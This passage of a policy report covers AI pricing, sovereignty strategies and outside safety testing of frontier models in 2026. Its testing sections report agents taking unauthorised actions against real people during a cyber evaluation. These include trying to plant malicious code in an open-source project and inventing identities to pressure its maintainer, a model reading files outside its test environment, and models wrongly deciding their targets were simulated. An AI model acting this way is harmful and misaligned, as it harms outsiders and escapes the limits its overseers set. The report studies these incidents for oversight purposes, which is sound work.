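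Prices outside the United States are harder to find. Oxford has offered ChatGPT Edu to all its students and staff since the 2025/26 academic year without publishing the fee. Oxford Law Blogs' *Wrong Way Round* gives the University of Pennsylvania's price as $13 per user per month. For Oxford's 43,000 people, that rate would come to $6.7 million a year, and Cal State's to about $1 million. A ministry in Delhi or Nairobi preparing to negotiate with OpenAI has to guess where in that range a foreign university's price falls, while OpenAI knows every price it has agreed to. Some national deals have no published price. Iceland gave OpenAI access to language data in return for access to its models, according to Stanford HAI.

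Two American renewals are too few to show whether providers will raise prices on locked-in customers, especially in a growing market, where the theory predicts that prices will stay low. Cal State's next renewal, in mid-2029, will be a better test because its staff and students will have had four and a half years to build courses and software around ChatGPT.

### Whether AI companies should pay universities

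Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, argues in the post *Wrong Way Round* that money is flowing in the wrong direction between Oxford and OpenAI. When Oxford adopts ChatGPT, other universities and governments take it as a sign that the product is safe and respectable. OpenAI uses Oxford's name in its marketing and learns where its models fail across dozens of disciplines, while Oxford faces the complaints if something goes wrong.

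Eidenmueller estimates that about 31,700 people at Oxford will use the service and that it is worth $120 to $240 a year to each of them, or about $4–8 million a year in total. He thinks OpenAI could gain tens of millions of dollars over several years if Oxford's example wins it even a few dozen other contracts. He argues that Oxford and OpenAI should split the combined gain equally, because neither could make the deal alone.

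A hypothetical example shows when this would lead OpenAI to pay Oxford. Suppose the service is worth $6 million a year to Oxford and costs OpenAI $1 million a year to run, while Oxford's name is worth $10 million a year to OpenAI. The deal then creates $15 million a year in net value, and an equal split gives each side $7.5 million. Oxford already gets $6 million from the service, so OpenAI would pay it $1.5 million. If Oxford's name were worth only $2 million, the deal would create $7 million, and Oxford would pay OpenAI $2.5 million. With these figures, OpenAI pays if Oxford's name is worth more than $7 million a year, but nobody has measured its value.

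The example also assumes that neither side has an alternative. OpenAI could advertise with Yale or Columbia, so it may gain little from Oxford. A famous name is also worth less to OpenAI each time another famous university signs. Eidenmueller's account of Oxford's alternatives is more persuasive. He points out that universities can run open-weight models, switch to Google or Microsoft, keep hosted models out of sensitive work, or leave publicly and explain why. Most of these options would work for a university without a famous name, and they would lower what OpenAI charges it, even if OpenAI never paid it anything.

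A public university in Pune or Lagos has little marketing value to OpenAI, but its country may have a great deal. OpenAI's promise of half a million free licences in India comes close to being a marketing expense. This is one reason for universities in the same country to negotiate together.

### What buyers get from "sovereign" products

Governments that want more than a discount can buy "sovereign" AI products. When Stanford HAI surveyed these products in July 2026, OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way, and Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are ready-made AI data centres, which national telephone companies often run.

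| Product | What the buyer or a local partner controls | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | Machines, data and choice of model | Supply of new chips and the software written for them |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Location of data and the encryption keys | Ownership and daily operation of the cloud |
| Bleu, a French cloud built on Microsoft's | Daily operation and staff access | The underlying technology |
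| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Machines on the buyer's premises, cut off from Microsoft's network | The software and its new versions |
| OpenAI for Countries | Location of data and adaptation to local needs | The model itself |

Nvidia gives its buyers the most control over models, because they can run any open-weight model on its machines, including Nvidia's own Nemotron. But switching to chips from AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code. Governments also need US permission to buy some chips, and US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

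Microsoft's customers can hold the encryption keys to their data outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to the company. This protects a university's archive better than its use of AI. A model has to read a question to answer it, and a university that fully controls its keys still loses the service if Microsoft stops providing it.

In France, companies that French firms majority-own or help run operate clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology, and they are seeking the country's highest security certificate. This arrangement is meant to keep the data out of reach of foreign courts and agencies. Stanford HAI considers the legal protection of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud narrower because Amazon owns it outright through German subsidiaries, even though staff living in the EU run it. Disconnected versions go furthest in shielding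 data, and their buyers are mostly defence and security agencies, but Stanford HAI doubts that all of them are as isolated as their sellers claim.

OpenAI sells access to its models but not ownership. A partner country can keep its data at home and adapt ChatGPT to its language, but it cannot inspect or change the underlying model. OpenAI coordinates these partnerships with the US government. It has also shelved its planned data-centre project in Britain, so a country may lose what it expected even without an order from Washington.

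Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's four writers consults for Google. The brief's main finding, that these products often deepen reliance on their sellers, does not serve those donors' interests. Its advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits them better, though the ownership of chip supply independently supports that advice.

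### Contract terms and government orders

A research ministry can reduce its dependence through the terms of an ordinary contract, though most such terms protect it from a company's decisions and not from a government's.

| Term | What it guards against | Effect during a government order |
|---|---|---|
| A year's notice before a model retires | Rushed migrations | None, if the order takes effect at once |
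| Fixed versions and a public log of changes | Results that shift under an unchanged name | None, because the service stops |
| Regular export of prompts, logs and tuning examples | Having to start again from nothing | Full, for copies the laboratory already holds |
| A licence to run the model on the buyer's machines | Retirement and closed accounts | Partial, unless the order also bans use |
| A refund for each day without service | Paying for nothing | Full, if the clause covers such orders |
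| A substitute agreed with a second supplier | Any interruption | Full, if the order does not reach that supplier |

Facchini tested GPT-4.1 and found changes under a dated name that should have meant a fixed model. A laboratory's version clause therefore needs to require the provider to report changes to the systems that run the model as well as to the model itself.

A right to export fine-tuned models would achieve little, because providers keep their own weights secret. A provider could hand over only the fine-tuning adjustments, but these are useless without the original model.

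Some software buyers protect themselves with escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the product and releases it if the supplier fails. This could help if an AI company went bankrupt, a possibility that Woodward and Rogoyski take seriously because AI companies borrow and spend far ahead of their earnings. It would help much less against an order like the one in June, because giving a restricted model's weights to a foreign university would be an export, which the government could block.

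Refunds are easy to write into a contract but cover little of the loss. If 50,000 researchers each have a $240 annual subscription, 19 days of service are worth about $625,000, or about 3% of the $19 million loss in the earlier example. A refund clause would still give the provider a financial reason to restore service quickly.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Stanford HAI sees these promises as an admission that the companies remain subject to American law. Lawsuits also take time, and the one over Fable 5 had produced no ruling when the government withdrew its order. The promises do not cover India, where Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's services in 2025.

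A long contract should also allow the buyer to leave early. In June 2026 British MPs urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end the health service's data contract with the American company Palantir, and to have the health service build a replacement or find a British supplier (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). A break clause gives the buyer bargaining power only if the buyer has begun work on a replacement before the break date.

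None of these clauses would have kept Fable 5 running. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the usual checks on suppliers had not prepared customers for this kind of event, because Anthropic had not failed and could not fix the problem. Of the terms in the table, only one providing a substitute beyond the US government's reach would have replaced the missing service, and the ministry would have had to arrange it before 12 June.

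### Four strategies after June 2026

The shutdown prompted an unusually open argument in Britain about how far a medium-sized country can reduce its dependence. On 7 July, six days after Fable 5 came back, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026). Its MPs warned that Britain could lose access to AI, space and quantum technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

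The previous Conservative government had a framework for sorting technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with partners, and those it only needed access to. The committee found that Labour ministers had not mentioned it in any publication. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, refused to list the technologies that needed investment because the list would show enemies where the country was weak. The MPs replied that Russia and China probably already knew the weaknesses and that secrecy mainly kept the information from British companies.

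The committee also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, in which Britain can stay secure by having something its partners need, without owning the whole technology. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the MPs cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence against this idea. Britain is a close American ally with a strong research base, but its scientists still lost access to Fable 5. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the ban had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

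#### Accepting dependence and negotiating access

The case for accepting dependence is that the alternatives are worse. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, published in January 2026, argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and slow, and impossible for most countries. It defines sovereignty as the ability to act with choice. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, has been one of the institute's largest donors, but the cost of training the best models supports the report's argument. A country that stops trying to match those models can spend the money on laboratories.

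The United Arab Emirates, a strong buyer, used its capital and energy to secure advanced models and a very large data-centre project. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries taking this route write down their access guarantees and the conditions under which the other side may suspend them.

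Most countries have less to offer, and the concessions sought from them may have nothing to do with AI. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes an informal agreement on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy that Britain and the United States signed in 2025. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks to complete the deal remain stuck on Britain's tax on digital companies and its online safety rules, and Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. If a research ministry relies on a deal like this, its scientists' access to AI models may depend on a tax dispute in which the ministry has no part.

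#### Hedging between suppliers

Hedging means using several foreign suppliers and building at home only where it matters most. Japan buys American chips and models while funding Japanese-language models for public services. For research, this is the cheapest of the four strategies because many laboratories can switch models with little new code, and each working alternative strengthens their position in routine price negotiations.

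Chatham House advises governments to require compatible systems when they buy AI, and to set aside money and agree contracts with substitute suppliers in advance. It warns that many countries lack the expertise that hedging requires, and that using American, Chinese and European technology together may make all three suppliers suspicious. The greater danger is relying on substitutes that can become unavailable at the same time. Contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would not have given most foreign laboratories access to either company's newest models in late June 2026.

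#### Pooling with other middle powers

Countries that are too small to bargain alone could bargain together. *Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR on 11 November, describes one camp that would accept dependence and another that wants other countries to rely on British technology in turn. IPPR mostly sides with the second camp but doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint by itself. It wants Britain to join other middle powers whose combined abilities would make them indispensable. IPPR also mentions an American request that laboratories keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so the worry extends beyond scientists' access. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) likewise urges Britain to advance this cooperation.

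The argument for pooling rests on bargaining power as well as shared costs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and South Korea acted together, the United States would face consequences for threatening to cut off any one of them. The MPs found this leverage inadequate when Britain tried to use it alone.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that no coalition can come close to matching American spending, and that US export rules already reach some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A Dutch embargo would also hurt chip buyers everywhere, including other coalition members, so Washington might not believe the threat. Pooling looks more promising when members don't need to threaten anyone, such as when they buy computing time or negotiate subscriptions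 together.

#### Building at home

Only a country with its own models and machines can be sure no one else will switch them off. Building them also trains engineers who can judge foreign products, which improves the country's bargaining position even if its scientists keep using ChatGPT. The British government has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

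That sum would pay for roughly one frontier training run, since Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars each by 2027. A country can always afford to copy older models. By their estimate, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost a few million in 2026. They estimate that a useful national portfolio, with local machines running open-weight models and staff who can adapt them, would cost tens to hundreds of millions. Foreign companies can also buy what a country builds. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Chatham House considers the loss of DeepMind a strategic failure for Britain.

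### What Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests

Satellite navigation is a longer-running test of these strategies. The United States runs GPS and used to deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. In 1996 it promised to keep civilian GPS free worldwide, and in May 2000 it stopped degrading the signal. European governments still approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, despite lobbying against it by American defence officials. Galileo's first services began in late 2016, and the system had cost roughly €10 billion by about 2020.

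The US government could still deny access to GPS in a crisis, and one president's promise does not bind the next. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their government. Europeans who trusted the American promise have had free civilian GPS ever since, so the loss that Galileo insured them against has not happened, whereas Anthropic's customers did lose Fable 5.

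Galileo also improved Europe's position before any of its satellites were in service. Once it was clear that Europe would go ahead, the United States negotiated, and in 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. Ordinary phones now combine GPS with Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems, so their owners have a backup to GPS without paying extra or noticing it. Research laboratories would have a similar backup for AI only if they routinely sent work to several models, including one outside American control.

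The comparison with Galileo gives much less support to building a frontier model. A navigation system has a fixed job, and a signal that could locate a ship in 2016 can still do so today, but a model that matched the best in the world at launch would fall behind within months. Public spending like that on Galileo makes more sense for things that keep their value, such as language recordings, scientific datasets and trained staff.

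Galileo also shows the weakness of pooling. Britain helped to pay for the system and its companies built parts of it, but after leaving the EU it lost access to the encrypted service for governments. It considered building a national system at an estimated £3–5 billion and dropped the plan in 2020. A country that falls out with its partners could also lose access to a shared supercomputer, but it could keep its copy of a shared model if the partners had published the weights.

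## Who gets to test advanced models from outside

In September 2026 Britain lost early access to one of Anthropic's strongest models, despite being a close American ally. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test the most advanced models, but AISI can test a closed model before launch only if the company agrees. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements, though most of the companies it works with are American. Other governments need American companies' permission both to use hosted models and to inspect them.

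### What a tester needs

A company can let an organisation use a restricted model without letting it judge whether the model is safe. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives approved partners its Mythos models, mainly serves defenders. An evaluator needs early access, a version with fewer safeguards, enough time and the freedom to publish.

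Early access matters because it lets a company fix the faults testers find before customers use the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

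A provider's filters can hide what a hosted model can do, and an attacker may get past them. AISI can switch these filters off because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report*. Developers also frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Time matters because models behave differently from one attempt to the next. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least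 once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 1% of runs, a tester who has time for 43 runs has a 35% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 300 runs.

The table shows who can refuse each of these things for a closed model, and what a tester can still do after a refusal.

| What the tester needs | Who can refuse | What the tester can do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | The provider, or a government that asks it to wait | Test the public version after launch |
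| Fewer safeguards | The provider | Look for ways around the public filters |
| Time | The provider, which sets the launch date | Continue after launch, until the model changes or retires |
| Freedom to publish | The tester's own government, or the provider by contract | Publish results from public versions, within the terms of use |

### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute without that power "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

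Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules.

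These powers would not have given the EU early access to Mythos 5.1. The Act generally does not cover testing and development before a company puts a model on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. But the public model Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model with stronger filters. The AI Office could arguably have used Fable's sale in Europe to demand access to that underlying model, though only after launch. Before evaluating a model, the Office must also find that the company's documents are insufficient or have a systemic risk to investigate, so an evaluation is likely to take longer than the few weeks before a launch.

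A legal power may even reduce voluntary cooperation. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term, so each evaluator still has to negotiate.

The American system is formally voluntary. Companies reportedly lobbied to shorten the government's pre-launch review from 90 days to the 30 set in President Trump's order of 2 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government uses a classified threshold to decide which models are covered. Axios reports that the framework completed in August applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either.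 During the review, companies are supposed to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The White House chose not to publish the framework, so allied governments have to guess how it works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Companies may not feel free to decline government requests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a July CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The June order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models also gives providers good reason to agree.

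### Who tested which model in 2026

By May, five American developers had agreements with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Microsoft also signed an agreement with AISI, the British institute.

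AISI's access became less regular after the summer.

| Model | Launch | Access for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Tested, with results in April |
| Mythos 5 | June, to selected partners | Tested in July with filters off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June, to selected partners at first | Tested in July with filters off |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected US organisations | None before launch, according to the Financial Times |
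| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none before launch, after a White House request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested with filters off; timing unclear |

#### The Mythos 5.1 dispute

The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

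One possible reason is pressure from the US government. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. But Ticong points out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been limited to selected US organisations.

Security concerns may be another reason, because AISI's own testing had gone wrong a few weeks earlier. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with the filters off and the internet available. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

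Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI accepted that it should have monitored the tests as they ran. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until about the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some outside cyber tests. A company could reasonably have hesitated to hand over a stronger model that August, but such caution doesn't explain why American organisations received Mythos 5.1, or why OpenAI gave AISI its new GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. AISI tested Astra for unauthorised attacks entirely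 in simulation, so it had a safe way to test Mythos 5.1 too.

Retaliation for AISI's critical August report is also possible, but no direct evidence supports it. American pressure seems the most likely explanation, given what officials said later that month, although security concerns may have contributed.

In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Because of the exclusion, British testers could not check this improvement before launch. The model did have some outside testing, since Anthropic reports that a partner saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

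#### What Washington asked for

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Earlier reports of American pressure had been unconfirmed. The story cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. IPPR's statement that Washington asked laboratories to hold models back is therefore well supported.

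The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim appears to conflict with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless the US review of Astra had already finished.

The request was about who tests first, but the order can decide whether AISI gets any time to test. If a company finishes a model 35 days before launch and the US review takes 30 days, AISI has five days left, or none if the company finishes only 30 days before launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story. AISI could have bought access to these models like any other customer, but the public versions have their filters turned on.

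On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters asked the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is less well confirmed than the request, and it lets companies share models but does not require them to.

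AISI's later work fits the Telegraph's account, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November. With the filters off, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test covered only OpenAI's models, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test models from other laboratories. It is unclear whether AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, or what it received from Anthropic and Google in October and November.

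#### ENISA and the older model

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the offer was withdrawn days later because of the American export order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after the model's launch, and Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not have Mythos 5.1.

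Delayed access to Anthropic's models matters less for ENISA's work than it would for a safety evaluation. ENISA mainly helps Europe defend its networks, and even an older model can find vulnerabilities that need fixing. The results of a safety evaluation would describe a model that Anthropic had already replaced. ENISA had to negotiate for access much as a company would, because the AI Act gives the power to demand it to the AI Office.

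### Whether dependence weakens oversight

According to one argument, a state's dependence on a provider's models weakens oversight of them. The state and its testers know that the provider, or the government it answers to, can withhold the models, so they avoid giving offence, and the public learns less about the models' faults. This conclusion follows only if each step holds.

The Next Web reported that Britain asked Washington in June for an exemption from the export order and was refused. AISI depends on providers even more heavily than British scientists do, because a chemist who loses Claude can switch to an open-weight model, whereas AISI needs Claude itself to find out what Claude can do.

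The events of September show that companies can withhold a model and that Washington can ask them to. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start" and thinks it unserious to base British AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of safety institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain's rules on online speech were the obstacle.

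#### Whether testers hold back

The claim that testers avoid offending companies has the weakest support. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson who was asked about the model in September. Without criticising the company, the spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and cited the test of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the system was working. The government's careful public statements are weak evidence that the testers changed their findings.

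AISI has published unfavourable findings about the models it tests. Its August report attributed most of the unauthorised behaviour to Mythos 5. On 28 September, four days after the news of the White House request, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which found that OpenAI's newest model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's filters off, so AISI did not lose its access to OpenAI's models by criticising them.

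AISI also published a critical study of Mythos 5 on 23 October, weeks after losing early access to its successor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A tester trying to win back Anthropic's favour would probably not have published this. The cooperation also survived, since AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic carried out its own analysis of the incident.

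These reports cannot rule out quieter forms of caution. A tester might drop a sensitive experiment, soften a sentence or delay a report until interest in the model had faded. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra weeks after the launch, though careful checking could explain that. The agreements between AISI and the companies would be better evidence, especially any right to review drafts. Researchers could also compare how long AISI takes to publish good and bad findings about the same company.

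The clearest restriction on publishing in 2026 came from a tester's own government. In June, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's order. A month earlier, CAISI's previous director had reportedly been forced out after four days in the job. CAISI has better access to American models than any foreign institute and can test them in classified settings, but this did not protect its freedom to publish. An institute in London may therefore be freer to criticise an American model than one in Washington, if it can get access to the model.

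#### Why companies might still cooperate

Companies benefit from outside tests. AISI's earlier findings helped Anthropic improve its safeguards, and a good result from a respected institute reassures customers. RUSI adds that a company trusted by the US government may find it easier to win public contracts. Providers therefore have a reason to seek outside approval, but not necessarily from Britain. Anthropic could replace AISI with American testers for Mythos 5.1, much as OpenAI could replace Oxford with Yale in its marketing.

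AISI's bargaining power also depends on remaining better than its substitutes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, a company that leaves AISI out loses some of the best available testing, which should make a permanent break less likely. An incident like the one in July weakens that bargaining power.

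Nobody can refuse a tester access to an open-weight model that is already public. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models on cybersecurity tasks without needing the developers' help. It found that the two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI published its assessments of the same two models in far more detail than most of its work on unreleased American models.

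These tests show what anyone can already do with a downloaded model, which matters for security planning. They also roughly indicate what the best closed models could do some months ago. But they don't measure a particular closed model's safeguards or its tendency to take unauthorised actions. One model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 behaved very differently when they faced the same challenge in July.

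Early testing also has limits. RUSI warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better, because companies admit that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for real attacks and that the results depend on the tools around the model. Records of hosted models show that a provider can also change a model after the audit. Regular testing after launch needs less permission and could replace part of what an institute loses when a company denies it early access.

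### Countries without a testing institute

Most African governments have no body comparable to AISI. When governments launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member. A ministry in Accra or Dakar therefore relies mostly on the companies' own documents, reports by foreign institutes and tests that local researchers run on public models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a Norwegian research centre compared Anthropic's system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open and checkable the reporting was. The centre didn't test the models. Such a review can show that a company has stopped reporting a test or has described it more vaguely, but not that the reported numbers are right. A small university department could do the same, since the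 work needs only a few skilled readers.

AISI publishes many of its reports, so governments without an institute can read them for free. They cover risks that are much the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to attack computer networks. If AISI loses access to American models, these governments also lose one of their few outside sources on those models, and they have no say in the negotiations. Chatham House similarly argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that all countries would need in a shared crisis.

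Foreign institutes are less likely to answer local questions. A health ministry might want to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa, or whether its safety filters work as well in Wolof as in English. Local researchers can test this themselves on the public version, which is the right one to test because patients and students will use it. If a failure occurs once in a hundred answers, about 300 varied prompts in each language would give a 95% chance of catching it. Masakhane's members already have much of the necessary experience, although their best-known tests measure ability more than safety.

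Researchers who test a hosted model through a customer account still need some goodwill from the provider, which may suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Their testing would be independent, but like any other customer, they could not examine the model without its filters or a version awaiting release. They could go much further with open-weight models, where the main obstacle is access to chips.

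Countries could obtain more by negotiating access together. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A shared African testing team could offer companies and foreign institutes the people they lack to judge answers in dozens of languages. But the British experience suggests that such an agreement might not secure reliable access. A request from one White House office was enough to interrupt AISI's access, even though AISI had money, expertise and years of cooperation with American companies.
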